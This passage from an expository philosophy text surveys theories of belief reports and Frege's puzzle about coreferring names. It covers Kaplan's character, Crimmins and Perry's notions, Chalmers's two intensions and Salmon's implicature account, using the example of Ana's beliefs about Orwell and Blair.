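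Some philosophers doubt that indexicals are special here. Spencer (1998), in *On the Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that three of Perry's arguments do not show that the problem is unique to indexicals. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever wrote in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he had in mind. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* agrees with Perry and extends his reply to other sceptics.

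Names can raise the same problem as indexicals. If Ana buys a book because she believes that Orwell wrote it, "she believes that Blair wrote it" doesn't explain the purchase unless we add that she believes Blair is Orwell. Another of Perry's examples is better evidence that indexicals are special. Two lost campers trust the same guidebook and would mark all the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are. Ana is missing the information that Orwell is Blair, which we can state without indexicals. The campers can agree on every sentence without indexicals and still disagree about whether this is Gilmore Lake.

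Spencer also objects that Perry's solution lets too much count as sharing an indexical belief, and Kaplan leaves open the related problem of what it takes to keep such a belief over time. Suppose you believe on Tuesday that it is a nice day today. You can't keep that belief until Wednesday just by continuing to believe under the character of "It is a nice day today", since that would now be a belief about Wednesday. But Kaplan thinks it isn't enough to believe the old content under just any character. So we can't determine whether someone has kept a belief from content alone or character alone.

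(Indexical thought plays a larger part still for Ludwig (1993), in *Direct Reference in Thought and Speech*, who holds that we refer directly in thought only to ourselves at a time.)

### Do reports depend on character?

A theory of what someone believes, and of how she believes it, isn't yet a theory of belief reports. Kaplan only sketched one. Adapted from his outline, it reads:

"A believes that p" is true at time t if and only if, at t, A accepts some character whose content is p in a context where A is the thinker and t is the time.

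The formula requires A to believe the content under some character, but the report doesn't specify which one. This is why Orwell could truly say "Ana believes that I wrote *Animal Farm*". But it also means that "He believes that his trousers are on fire" was true of the man at the window before he recognised himself, though most of us would hesitate to say so.

One might try to make reports more informative by letting "believes" take the character of the that-clause into account. Kaplan thinks that English does not work like this. He calls an operator that acts on character a monster, and he claims that English has none and that nobody could add one to it. (An operator here is an expression, like "it is possible that", that forms a new sentence from a sentence.) If "in some contexts it is true that" were a monster, then "In some contexts it is true that I am not tired now" would be true so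 long as somebody, somewhere, at some time was not tired. In English, the sentence can only be about the speaker and the present moment. To shift the reference of an indexical, English speakers have to quote it. Kaplan credits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with this pair:

- Otto said "I am a fool."
- Otto said that I am a fool.

In the first, the fool is Otto. In the second, it is the person reporting what Otto said. "Believes" behaves like "said that" here.

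The ban faces two objections. Linguists such as Philippe Schlenker cite languages like Amharic, where a sentence that looks like "John says that I am a hero" can mean that John calls himself a hero. Rabern argues in *Monsters in Kaplan's logic of demonstratives* that Kaplan's own formal language contains monsters. What a variable such as x refers to depends on an assignment of things to variables, and Kaplan later treated the assignment as part of the context. Whether "for every x, x is mortal" is true depends on what "x is mortal" expresses under other assignments, so the words "for every x" act on its character. Stevens (2020) defends the ban by arguing that the proposed counterexamples work much like quotation. The ban seems more plausible as a description of "I" in English belief reports than as a law about every possible language.

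A report could still depend on character in a looser way. Perhaps "You believe that I am in danger" is true only if you would put your belief by saying "You are in danger" to me. In 1983 the American philosopher Mark Richard described a case that tests this idea. A man is speaking to a woman on the phone. He can also see a woman in a phone booth across the street, with a runaway steamroller heading towards her, and he does not realise that she is the woman he is speaking to. He waves to warn her, but says nothing about it into the phone. He would accept "She is in danger", pointing at the booth, and reject "You are in danger", speaking into the phone. The argument then goes like this:

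1. The woman sees a man waving at her and says into the phone, "The man watching me believes that I am in danger." This is true.
2. The man hears this and replies, "Yes, the man watching you believes that you are in danger." He has only agreed with her, so this is true as well.
3. He is the man watching her. "The man watching you" is outside the that-clause, where nobody objects to swapping terms for the same person. So if he said "I believe that you are in danger", that would be true too.

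Yet he would sincerely deny it, and most people who hear the story would too. If the argument works, a report can be true even when the believer rejects its that-clause under the character the reporter gives it. Our sense that such a report is false would then be unreliable, which would weaken the case for thinking that O and B, the two reports about Ana, differ in truth value.

One could resist the argument by saying that the conversation changes between the second step and the third. When someone says "I believe that you are in danger", we expect him to be thinking of his listener as the person he is talking to. We have no such expectation about a stranger at a window. If these expectations affect how the believer must be thinking for a report to be true, the second remark can be true and the third false. But then two remarks by one man in one phone call differ in truth only because of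 how he refers to himself, which is hard to accept. Even someone who accepts it has to give up the simple view that the character of the that-clause must match the believer's.

### Two names with one character

So far, Kaplan's theory has done well with indexicals. Unfortunately, Ana's puzzle is about names, and names are not indexicals on his view. Many people are called Aristotle, but Kaplan says that they have different names with the same spelling, much as "bank" is two words. Context helps us work out which word a speaker is using. Once we know that, the word has the same content in every context. It follows that character cannot separate Ana's two beliefs:

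1. "George Orwell" has Orwell as its content in every context, so its character is a function that always returns Orwell.
2. "Eric Blair" has the same man as its content in every context, so its character also always returns Orwell.
3. Functions with the same value in every case are the same function, so the two names have one character.
4. By Kaplan's own principle, the character of a whole sentence depends only on the characters of its parts. So "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" and "Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*" have the same character.
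5. If cognitive significance is character, the two sentences have the same cognitive significance. But Ana rationally accepts one and rejects the other.

Kaplan conceded this in comments published with *Demonstratives* in 1989. The point also threatens his claim that competent speakers know the characters of their words, since Ana does not know that these two names share a character. Kaplan adds that he might invent a name, hear it years later with its pronunciation changed by other dialects, and learn it as a new word without recognising it as his own.

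Lifting the ban on monsters would not help here. Even if "believes" operated on character, it would operate on the same character for both O and B.

The problem also arises with demonstratives. Recanati (1990), in *Direct Reference, Meaning, and Thought*, imagines a speaker who points through one window and says "This ship is a steamer", then points through another and says "This ship is not a steamer". She doesn't know that both windows show parts of one very long ship. She is not irrational, so she must be thinking of the ship in two ways, but the linguistic rule for "this ship" is the same both times. Kaplan could reply that the two gestures differ, since he was attracted to the idea that the type of gesture is part of a sentence's character. But he thought this would only postpone the problem.

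Recanati concludes more generally that the way a person thinks of a thing is a psychological matter, which we cannot determine from the character of her words. Even the rule for "I" is different from a way of thinking. When Ana says "I am tired" and Ben understands her, the rule is the same for both of them, but she thinks "I am tired" and he thinks "She is tired".

Anyone who wants to explain Ana's two beliefs by meaning now faces a dilemma. The rules that all competent speakers share do not distinguish "Orwell" from "Blair". Ana distinguishes the names by such things as her memory of a book cover and of a passage about Burma, but these vary from person to person, so Carla can't be attributing them to Ana merely by using the name.

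### Looking for something finer than character

Kaplan later suggested that the name itself might explain the difference between two ways of thinking of the same object. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are different words even if they mean the same, and thinking of Venus with one may simply be different from thinking of it with the other. If we identify words by their histories and not by their sound, each name's history also connects it to its bearer. Names, which are public, would then fill most of the roles Frege gave to senses.

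This handles Ana, and Penny too, with her "furze" and "gorse". But it does not help with Peter, whose two beliefs involve the single name "Paderewski". He treats the name as two words, but if that makes it two, we are no longer identifying words by their public histories. Marie's case raises the opposite problem. She uses "Londres" and the reporter uses "London", so if the words were part of what the report attributes to her, the report would be false.

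Another idea is to assign characters to mental symbols instead of public words. Recanati mentions that Jerry Fodor and others have described narrow content, the part of a thought's content that depends only on the thinker's internal state, as a function from contexts to contents. Suppose Ana has one mental symbol she expresses with "Orwell" and another she expresses with "Blair". In her actual context, both stand for the same man. But if someone in the same internal state as Ana lived where the author and the policeman were two people, that person's symbols would stand for two different people. So Ana's two symbols have different functions from contexts to contents, even though the two public names have the same character.

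However, the same dilemma arises for mental symbols when we ask what rule fixes the reference of each one. If the rule is something like "the author of the short novel I read at school", it depends on Ana's own history, and Carla's symbol for Orwell will have a different character. If the rule is a general one, such as "the person from whom the information stored with this symbol comes", everyone can share it. But then Ana's two symbols follow the same rule, just as the two uses of "this ship" did, and they differ only in being two separate symbols.

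In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (1995) gives each of a thinker's concepts two intensions, instead of looking for one thing that is both shared and fine-grained enough. An intension is a function from possible worlds to things in those worlds. His standard example is the concept *water*, which he considers alongside XYZ, an imagined substance that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O.

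- The primary intension tells us what the concept refers to in a world if that world turns out to be the actual one. If the clear liquid in our lakes turned out to be XYZ, our concept would refer to XYZ.
- The secondary intension tells us what the concept refers to in other possible situations, given how the actual world is. Since the liquid in our lakes is in fact H₂O, the concept picks out H₂O in all of them.

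We can write F(v, w) for what the concept refers to in world w if v turns out to be actual. The primary intension looks at the same world in both roles and gives F(v, v). The secondary intension holds the actual world a fixed and gives F(a, w). (Strictly, v is a "centred" world, one with a marked person and time, so that a concept like *I* has something to pick out.)

Centred worlds resemble Kaplan's contexts, but Chalmers's primary intensions belong to one thinker's concepts, not to public words. Primary intensions also don't require anyone in the centred world to be speaking or thinking. If the person at the centre turned out to be in a coma, the concept *I* would still pick out that person.

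For Ana's two concepts, the results look like this:

| If the actual world turned out to be one where... | Ana's *Orwell* refers to | Ana's *Blair* refers to |
|---|---|---|
| one man wrote the novel and served in Burma (as he did) | Orwell | Orwell |
| two different men did these things | the novelist | the policeman |

The primary intensions differ in the second row, and Chalmers takes them to govern how a person reasons. That is why Ana can rationally accept one sentence and reject the other, and why she would learn something from the identity. The secondary intensions are the same because both concepts in fact refer to Orwell and therefore pick him out in every other possible situation.

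On Chalmers's account, Carla's utterance of O is true if Ana has a belief that meets two conditions. Its secondary intension must match that of Carla's that-clause, so that it is about the right man and attributes the right property to him, and its primary intension must be suitable for the words Carla used. Ana does not have to think of Orwell in the same way Carla does. This account avoids the variance problem in its original form and keeps the difference between O and B, but it gives up the simple idea that a report relates the believer only to the content of the that-clause.

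The account now depends largely on what "suitable" means. Descriptive similarity won't do, for the same reason it failed for Frege. Requiring the believer to express the concept with the reporter's word works for Ana, but it is too strict for Marie, who has no word "London", and too loose for Peter, who expresses two concepts with "Paderewski". "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" sounds true after a concert, because his concept of the pianist is the relevant one, but false in a discussion of Polish prime ministers. The two intensions of Peter's concepts are the same in both conversations, so we can't tell from them alone which concept a reporter is talking about.

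## One content, different mental representations

There may be no difference in meaning between Ana's two ways of thinking of Orwell, although senses, characters and intensions are all attempts to find one. She may simply have two mental representations of him, much as an address book can have two entries for one person. Both stand for Orwell and contribute only Orwell himself to the content of a belief, but one is linked to the name "Orwell" and the other to the name "Blair".

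This is enough to explain what she does. When someone asks her whether Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*, the name activates the first representation, which is part of a belief that he wrote the book, so she says yes. The name "Blair" activates the second, which isn't part of any such belief, so she says no when asked whether Blair wrote it. She can't find a contradiction by reflection because she has no information that the two representations stand for the same man.

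Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, work this picture out in detail. For them a belief is a particular thing in one person's mind, which begins and ends like a headache. It contains an *idea*, which stands for a property or relation, and one or more *notions*, which stand for individuals. A notion is a notion of Orwell mainly because of its origin: Ana formed it to keep track of information about him. Call her two notions n₁ (the author) and n₂ (the policeman), and let W be her idea of having written *Animal Farm*. Then there are two beliefs she could have:

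- b₁, with the structure (W, n₁)
- b₂, with the structure (W, n₂)

Both would have the content ⟨Orwell, having written *Animal Farm*⟩. Ana has b₁ and lacks b₂.

Crimmins and Perry doubt that any finer kind of content could replace mental representations in distinguishing beliefs. They argue that whatever abstract objects we use to classify beliefs, we can find someone with two beliefs that fall under the same object, as Kripke's Peter seems to have about Paderewski. They compare this to Kant's reply to Leibniz that two drops of water could be exactly alike and still be two.

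Their account also fits Ben, who knows that Orwell is Blair. When he learned this, he could have merged his two notions into one, or kept both and linked them. Linking them would explain why he can separate the two again when someone tells him that Orwell is not Blair.

### Does psychology need finer contents?

We normally explain what people do and feel by citing what they believe. If two beliefs have the same content, it is hard to see how one could explain something that the other could not. *Solving Frege's Puzzle* (Heck 2012) tests this with the example of Fred, who reads in a newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is not much affected. Later, his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens, Fred's eccentric neighbour, has died, and Fred is very upset. But "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name. So if believing is only a relation to a singular proposition, Fred already believed that Clemens had died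 after reading the newspaper.

Even if a different belief upset Fred, namely that his neighbour had died, the simple view does not explain why he acquired it only when the grocer spoke. On that view, he had believed since reading the paper that Clemens had died, and he had known for years that Clemens was his neighbour. The same difficulty arises if his new belief was that a man named "Sam Clemens" had died, or that Clemens had died and was his neighbour, because he already had the premises for those beliefs too.

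People often have two mental representations of one thing without realising it. Heck, for example, looked out of the window at a cat and took a minute or two to realise that it was Joe, Heck's own indoor cat, who had escaped. Whenever we recognise something, we discover that two representations stand for the same thing. Jerry Fodor once suggested that such cases are exceptions to the laws of psychology, but they are too common for that.

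Heck concludes that the grocer gave Fred a new belief, but not one with a new content. To infer that his neighbour has died, Fred needs:

1. a belief with the content ⟨Clemens, having died⟩,
2. a belief with the content ⟨Clemens, being Fred's neighbour⟩, and
3. a connection between them that lets him take it for granted that both concern the same man.

After reading the paper, Fred had beliefs with both contents, but they weren't connected in this way. Heck calls the connection a formal relation. The connection can't be another belief that Clemens is Clemens, because Fred would then need something to connect that belief to the other two, and so on without end.

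Frege would say that the beliefs are connected when they contain the same sense. Heck replies that the explanation depends only on which beliefs are connected, not on which senses they contain. If we swapped the sense Fred attaches to "Twain" with the one he attaches to "Clemens", we would explain his inferences in the same way.

A Fregean may suspect that this is only a dispute about the word "content". Heck agrees that it would be for some views. Many philosophers say that belief relates a person to both a proposition and a way of thinking of it. If the way of thinking helps to explain behaviour just as a sense would, Heck sees little reason not to count it as part of the content. But a formal relation holds between two beliefs and is not part of either one. Fred's beliefs about Twain are related to one another in the same way as his beliefs about Clemens are.

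### Why it seems like a difference in content

Fodor's version of the view mentions particular mental symbols, which makes it hard to explain what different people have in common. Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, discusses an example from Murat Aydede in which Superman is real and a villain is attacking a crowd while Clark Kent stands nearby. Some people beg Kent to put on his costume, but many others run away. Those who run seem to do so for the same reason, but their brains and memories differ so much that they probably don't share any one representation of Kent.

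Rupert thinks they don't need to. Each of them has a pair of representations of Superman. Only one of the pair is active when they look at Kent, and it activates other representations with contents like *mild-mannered*. People can share this pattern without sharing the representations, and the contents that describe it are ordinary ones anyone can have.

Many philosophers find this unconvincing. Thinking of someone as Orwell seems to differ from thinking of him as Blair because it leads to different conclusions about him. Jesse Prinz argues that since we tell such beliefs apart by the inferences people draw, the difference must lie in content. Rupert replies that we would think this even if it were false, because of how we learn words. If a parent points at a zebra and says "Look at the fep zebra", the child will doubt that "fep" means *striped*, since all zebras have stripes, but *striped*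 would be a good guess if the parent had said "Look at the fep animal". Adults similarly use a description of an echidna to help them recognise the next one.

Because inferences help us find out what a word stands for, we come to expect that words we associate with different inferences stand for different things. Children sometimes take this too far. A child who learned about uncles in one setting and brothers in another may refuse to believe that Uncle Henry is her parent's brother. According to Rupert, we mistake inferences that helped connect a word with a thing for part of the word's meaning.

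This explains how we could be wrong about content, but it doesn't show that we are, and Rupert says he defends his view of content only indirectly. Ben's case is also harder to explain than the child's. The child's rule leads her to think there are two people, but Ben knows there is only one and still judges that Ana believes one thing and not the other. Rupert has to suppose that we keep tying content to inference even when we know that this habit has misled us about reference.

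### Reports about unmentioned representations

None of this shows that O, the report with "Orwell", and B, the report with "Blair", differ in truth value. Rupert points out that when speakers report beliefs, they choose names that help to predict behaviour. We can predict from O what Ana will say when someone mentions Orwell, whereas B would give us false expectations. But a true report can create false expectations. Heck thinks that such reports can differ in truth value, but admits to having no theory of their meaning that implies this.

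Hidden-indexical accounts try to provide one. Someone who says "It's raining" usually means that it is raining in a certain place, though none of the words refers to a place. Crimmins and Perry think that belief reports are about the believer's notions in the same unspoken way. In an ordinary conversation about Ana, the truth conditions are:

- O is true if and only if Ana has a belief whose content is ⟨Orwell, having written *Animal Farm*⟩ and in which n₁ stands for the author.
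- B is true if and only if Ana has a belief whose content is ⟨Orwell, having written *Animal Farm*⟩ and in which n₂ stands for the author.

The belief b₁ makes O true. Only b₂ could make B true, and Ana doesn't have it. Each name still contributes only its bearer, and the that-clauses still express the same proposition. But the reporter's choice of name helps show which notion he is talking about. Other things can show this too, so the same sentence about what Pierre thinks of London can be true in one conversation and false in another.

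Stephen Schiffer had already proposed a version that refers to types of representation. In the form given by McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, with T for the type that matters in the conversation, it reads:

"A believes that p" is true if and only if (∃m)(m is of type T, and A believes the proposition that p under m).

For O, T might be the type of representation that people form of an author from his books. If the reporter doesn't care how Ana thinks of the man, T can include every representation. This gives us the *de re* reading, on which B is true.

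Reports about groups seem to require types of representation. According to Crimmins and Perry, two people can't share a notion, just as they can't share a headache. So when Carla tells her reading group "Everyone here believes that Orwell was English", she can't be talking about a single notion that they all have. On Schiffer's version, she is saying that each of them believes the same proposition under some representation of type T. This improves on Frege's theory because it implies that they all believe the same thing.

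But it is hard to say what T is. The members of the group think of Orwell in different ways. They would all use the name "Orwell", but if T required believers to use the reporter's word, we couldn't say in English what Marie believes about London. If T includes every representation of Orwell, Carla's report could be true of someone who accepts "Blair was English" and rejects "Orwell was English". We also seem to need types to explain reports about someone who has never heard of Blair. Most people would say that B is false of her, but she has no second notion for the report to be about.

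Carla may not have any type of representation in mind. If she says "It's raining" and we ask where, she can tell us. But if she utters O and we ask which type she meant, she will probably not understand the question. Schiffer later criticized his own theory.

Crimmins (1992) describes the reference to representations as tacit. One could support this with Rupert's observation that people can track such differences without any theory of the mind. They know, for instance, not to say that Mary believes that Samuel Clemens wrote a book unless she has come across that name. Carla could also explain herself in ordinary words, such as "I mean the man whose name she saw on the cover". But "the man she thinks of as a novelist" would have served her just as well, and a belief could fit one description but not the other. If nothing in Carla's mind favours either description, it is unclear what she has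 said.

Lima proposes a way round this in *On Semantic Content, Belief-Content and Belief Ascription*. Suppose someone has painted some leaves green. "The leaves are green" is true if a photography student is looking for green things, but false if a biology student needs leaves with chlorophyll. Lima thinks the sentence has the same content both times, and the purpose of the conversation affects what counts as being green. Similarly, O and B could have the same content, while the name affects what counts as believing it. (Lima takes Ana's *thoughts* to differ in content, but the idea would work equally well with two representations.) On this view, Carla doesn't have to mean anything about representations. But she can also say "Ana believes that Orwell wrote it but not that Blair did", which would be true only if the standard for believing changed halfway through the sentence.

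### Comparing a belief with the reporter's sentence

Carla certainly knows one thing about her report, which is the sentence she put in the that-clause. Mark Richard's theory makes use of this. He replaces the proposition with a structure that pairs each expression with what it stands for:

⟨⟨"wrote *Animal Farm*", having written *Animal Farm*⟩, ⟨"George Orwell", Orwell⟩⟩

O is true if this structure is a good translation of a similar structure in Ana's mind, built from her own representations. What counts as a good translation varies with the conversation. When we contrast Ana's views about Orwell with her views about Blair, "Orwell" may translate only one of her two representations. When we don't care how she thinks of him, either name can translate either one.

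Ludwig and Ray (1998), in *Semantics for Opaque Contexts*, assume less. They want to state the truth conditions of belief reports in first-order logic without assuming that propositions, meanings or properties exist. Roughly, they take the that-clause to refer to the sentence it contains, and the report to be true if the believer has a belief with the same content as that sentence, as the reporter understands it. A Czech speaker who knows no English can have such a belief, because the English sentence is only used to indicate the belief's content.

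On this account, we can't infer B from O by the rule for swapping names, because the two that-clauses refer to different sentences. But O and B may still have the same truth value. If names contribute only their bearers, the two sentences about *Animal Farm* have the same content, and a belief that matches one also matches the other. To make B false, we would have to say what a belief must share with a sentence, besides content, to match it, which is the same problem as choosing a type of representation.

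McKinsey objects that if a report refers to its own words, "Larry believes that snow is white" can't say the same thing as its German translation. Richard accepts this. Ludwig and Ray face the same objection, but they could reply that a good translation only has to be true of the same believers.

### McKinsey's case against relations to propositions

McKinsey thinks these theories share the deeper mistake of treating believing as a relation to a proposition or to something built like one. An atheist and a theist can agree that Al believes that God is omniscient. But if there is no God, there is no individual to be part of a singular proposition. Schiffer's formula and Richard's theory would then both imply that the report isn't true, so the atheist could not consistently make it.

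I think this is his best argument. Crimmins and Perry can allow that Al has a belief with no content, since they say only that beliefs *normally* have one. But their truth conditions for reports still require a content. They could say that a report with an empty name is about Al's notion alone, but then such a report would work differently from O.

Another argument concerns irrational beliefs. Lois believes that Superman outweighs Clark Kent, so she believes of one man that he outweighs himself, though she doesn't realise it. If T includes every representation, Schiffer's formula seems to imply that "Lois believes that Superman is self-outweighing" is true, but surely it is false, because Lois isn't that confused. Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames reply that being self-outweighing is a further property, so the proposition that Superman is self-outweighing differs from the proposition that he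 outweighs Clark Kent. McKinsey answers that "x is self-outweighing" is just short for "x outweighs x". Crimmins and Perry can reply more simply that the self-outweighing report requires a single notion to fill both roles, whichever notion it is, and that Lois has no belief like that.

McKinsey also compares "Kripke is a philosopher and he's smart" with "Though Kripke is a philosopher, he's smart". Following Paul Grice, he holds that the two sentences express the same proposition and that "though" only suggests a contrast. Yet someone could believe the first without believing that though Kripke is a philosopher, he's smart. This argument is weaker, because we could equally conclude that Grice was wrong and that the contrast is part of the proposition the second sentence expresses.

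In McKinsey's own theory, a report classifies a belief by the linguistic meaning of the that-clause. Most names have no descriptive meaning, so reports that use them are *de re*. "Jack the Ripper" is an exception, and so perhaps are pen names while the public doesn't know who uses them. The French diplomat Alexis Léger published poems, among them *Anabase*, as St.-John Perse. Claudette, a student in the 1930s, admires both the diplomat and the poet without knowing that they are the same man. According to McKinsey, she doesn't believe that St.-John Perse is a brilliant diplomat, because the pen name means something like "the author of the works published under this name". But "Alexis Léger" is an ordinary name, so she does believe that Alexis Léger wrote *Anabase*.

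By the same reasoning, B is true, because "Eric Blair" is an ordinary name too. McKinsey thinks people reject such reports because they wrongly assume that the ordinary name also has a descriptive meaning. So on his theory, some reports with coreferring names differ in truth value, but O and B do not.

### Reports in the believer's own sense of a word

So far, the words in the that-clause have had the reporter's meaning. In *Belief or consequences*, Tancredi and Sharvit (2022) describe an exception. Hal thinks that "prime" applies to numbers one less than a perfect cube. He works out that 26 is 27 minus 1 and announces that 26 is prime. Someone who knows about his mistake can truly say that Hal believes 26 is prime, but that he does not believe 26 is *prime*. The first "prime" has Hal's meaning, which Tancredi and Sharvit call a *de translato* reading, while the second has the reporter's.

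They explain it with a theory based on inference. To judge whether "A believes that p" is true, we accept something A believes for the sake of argument and see whether p follows, sometimes with the help of our own beliefs. Suppose Mary writes in a test that 2 + 2 = 1 + 4 and that 1 + 4 = 7. Then we can say two things about her:

- She believes that 2 + 2 = 7, because this follows from her two answers.
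- She believes that 2 + 2 = 5, because this follows from her first answer and our own belief that 1 + 4 = 5.

This approach should also help with Al, because an atheist can accept Al's belief for the sake of argument.

If we apply it to Ana, the result depends largely on whose beliefs we may use. Her belief that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and Ben's belief that Orwell is Blair together imply that Blair wrote it. So B is true if Ben can rely on what he knows, but may be false otherwise. Tancredi and Sharvit explain the different readings of a report partly by which words move out of the that-clause in its underlying grammar. But B sounds the same on either reading, so Ben's listeners have to work out from the conversation whether he is relying on his own knowledge.

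## Reports that mislead without being false: Salmon and Ludwig on implicature

Listeners often infer things that a speaker hasn't said. Perhaps O, "Ana believes that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*", and B, the same report with "Eric Blair", differ only in what listeners infer from them. Both reports would then be true, and someone who uttered B would merely mislead people about how Ana thinks of the man. This answer drops Difference and keeps the view that a name contributes only its bearer, even in a that-clause. But its defenders have to explain why most people who hear Ana's story think B is false.

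### Conveying more than one says

Their explanations usually draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who coined the term "implicature" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Allott (2018) gives an everyday example in *Conversational Implicature*. Benjamin offers Amelia some chocolate cake, and she answers, "I'm on a diet." She has said only that she is on a diet, but Benjamin understands that she isn't having any cake.

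Grice thought that hearers can do this because they expect speakers to cooperate by saying what suits the purpose of the conversation. He divided this expectation into maxims, which Jungmann (2010) sets out in *The Implicature Theory*. Speakers should give as much information as people need and no more. They should not say what they believe to be false or what they have no evidence for. They should say what is relevant, and say it clearly, briefly and in good order.

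According to Speaks (2008), in *Conversational Implicature, Thought, and Communication*, a speaker conversationally implicates that p if, roughly:

1. people presume that she is following the maxims,
2. her remark fits the maxims only on the assumption that she thinks that p, and
3. she thinks that her hearers can see this, and can see that she thinks so too.

Benjamin asked about cake, so Amelia's diet would be irrelevant unless she thought it ruled out the cake. She also expects him to see the connection.

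Two of the features Grice listed for implicatures serve as tests. Hearers can calculate an implicature, meaning that they can justify it by an argument like the one about Amelia's diet. A speaker can also cancel it. Amelia could add "but I'll have a slice anyway" without contradicting herself, whereas she would contradict herself if she added "but I'm not on a diet". Circumstances can cancel an implicature too. If Benjamin had baked the cake for people on her diet, her answer would sound more like a yes.

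### Salmon: one belief, two guises

In his book *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), the American philosopher Nathan Salmon argued that reports like O and B express the same proposition. Salmon (1989), in *Illogical Belief*, restates the theory and answers two of its critics. To believe a proposition, he says, is to agree to it when taking it in a certain way. He calls such a way of taking a proposition a guise, and writes BEL(A, p, x) for "A agrees to p when taking it under guise x". Then:

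A believes p if and only if (∃x)(A is familiar with p by means of x, and BEL(A, p, x)).

This is like Schiffer's formula, except that any guise at all will do.

Let p be the proposition ⟨Orwell, having written *Animal Farm*⟩. Ana takes p under one guise, g₁, when she meets it in the sentence "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*", and under another, g₂, when she meets it in the sentence with "Eric Blair". So:

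- BEL(Ana, p, g₁)
- not BEL(Ana, p, g₂)

Agreeing to p under one guise is enough for believing it, so Ana believes p, and both O and B are true. Salmon says that a person *withholds* belief from p if she is familiar with p under some guise and does not agree to it under that guise. Ana therefore both believes p and withholds belief from it. She even believes that Orwell didn't write the book, because she accepts "Eric Blair did not write *Animal Farm*".

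More strangely, Salmon's theory implies that Ana believes that Orwell is Blair. She accepts "George Orwell is George Orwell", which for Salmon expresses the same proposition as "George Orwell is Eric Blair". So the usual summary of her situation, that she doesn't realise that Orwell is Blair, is literally false on his theory.

Salmon says little about what guises are, and defines them mainly by what they do. If a fully rational person has conflicting attitudes to p and to q, she must be taking them under different guises, even if p and q are the same proposition. Likewise, someone who meets the same object several times, and each time takes it for a new one, has a new way of taking it each time. This helps with Kripke's Peter, who thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two people, because he can have two guises for Paderewski without having two names.

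Guises differ from Frege's senses because they don't determine what a person is thinking about. Salmon supposes that two people who are exact duplicates could each meet a different object and take it in the same way. Guises also aren't part of what anyone believes.

Salmon also accepts the answer Kripke rejected, that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not. He adds that Pierre believes the contradictory conjunction too, since Pierre would assent to "Londres is pretty but London is not" in a mixture of French and English. Salmon thinks Kripke relies on the principle that, roughly, a rational person who believes one thing and sees that another follows trivially from it will either come to believe the second or give up the first. He holds that the principle fails in just these cases. Pierre can't discover the contradiction by logic alone if he thinks of the city in two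 ways and has no reason to connect them.

### Why a true report might sound false

Salmon gives a three-part explanation of why people nevertheless say that Ana doesn't realise that Orwell is Blair. First, they may confuse this with the correct claim that she doesn't realise that the *sentence* "Orwell is Blair" is true. But Salmon admits that even people who carefully distinguish the two claims are inclined to accept the false one.

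People may also be making a plausible but mistaken inference. When Ana hears "Orwell is Blair", she understands it and disagrees. They conclude that she doesn't believe the proposition, although they have observed only that she withholds belief from it under one guise.

Finally, speakers customarily use belief reports to convey the guise as well as the proposition. The that-clause specifies the proposition, and the choice of words suggests how the believer takes it. So someone who utters B suggests that Ana agrees to p when she meets it in the words "Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*". This suggestion is false, and people mistake it for part of what the speaker said.

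Salmon uses an inference to support the claim that the guise is not part of the literal content. Suppose that Floyd claims that Superman is mild-mannered, and that Lois believes anything Floyd says about Superman. It seems to follow that Lois believes that Superman is mild-mannered. But the premises contain no information about how she takes the proposition, so the inference would be invalid if the conclusion contained such information.

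This argument is weaker than it looks because we naturally imagine Floyd using the name "Superman" and Lois hearing him. If he had said "Clark Kent is mild-mannered", most people would hesitate to conclude that Lois believes this about Superman. Salmon can reply that they are again judging what the report suggests rather than its content. But they could also have been judging what the report suggests when they accepted the original inference, in which case their acceptance isn't evidence about content either.

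Salmon has a better argument in *A Millian Heir Rejects the Wages of Sinn* (1990), from a case like Penny's "furze" and "gorse". Sasha learns the synonyms "ketchup" and "catsup" from the labels on bottles and concludes that they are different condiments, so "Catsup is ketchup" would surprise him. But he understands both words, since he learned each the way many people learn at least one of them. So a sentence that would surprise someone doesn't have to differ in content from one that wouldn't.

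In Salmon's view, Sasha is surprised by information about the words. An utterance of "Catsup is ketchup" can convey to him that the two words mean the same, but the sentence itself does not express this. Ana would similarly learn something about two names. Salmon adds that Frege's argument, if it worked, would also count against Frege's own view, because people can attach the same description to two words, as many do with "Feynman" and "Gell-Mann". Salmon's own concepts of beeches and elms are the same apart from the words, yet "Elm wood is beech wood" would be startling news to him.

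### Ludwig: what the choice of a name suggests

Kirk Ludwig also defends the view that names contribute only their bearers, but he relies on Grice more directly than Salmon, who mentions an established practice and leaves open how far it fits Grice's theory. Speaks cites section 5 of Ludwig's *Singular Thought and the Cartesian Theory of Mind* (1996) as a defence that explicitly appeals to conversational implicature.

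Such a defence needs an argument by which a hearer could infer the believer's way of thinking from the reporter's words. Jungmann constructs one using Recanati's *maxim of faithfulness*. Under this maxim, unless reporters have a reason not to, they should refer to a thing with an expression the believer would use, as far as differences of language allow, or at least respect the believer's point of view. One can see this as an application of Grice's maxim about giving enough information, since a faithful report is usually more informative.

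Suppose, then, that Carla asks Ben what Ana thinks about the authorship of *Animal Farm*, and Ben answers with B. Carla could reason as follows:

1. Ben has said that Ana believes, of a certain man, that he wrote *Animal Farm*. He would have said the same thing if he had used "Orwell".
2. He had both names available, and it would have been no more trouble to use the other one.
3. I have no reason to think that he is being uncooperative. So he is probably respecting Ana's point of view in choosing "Blair".
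4. He could be doing that only if he thinks that Ana would accept "Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*".
5. He knows that I can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop me.
6. So he has implicated that Ana would accept that sentence.

Ben's report is true, but he has implicated something false by it. If he had used "Orwell", Carla could have reasoned in the same way and reached a true conclusion. O is therefore the better report, though the two have the same literal content.

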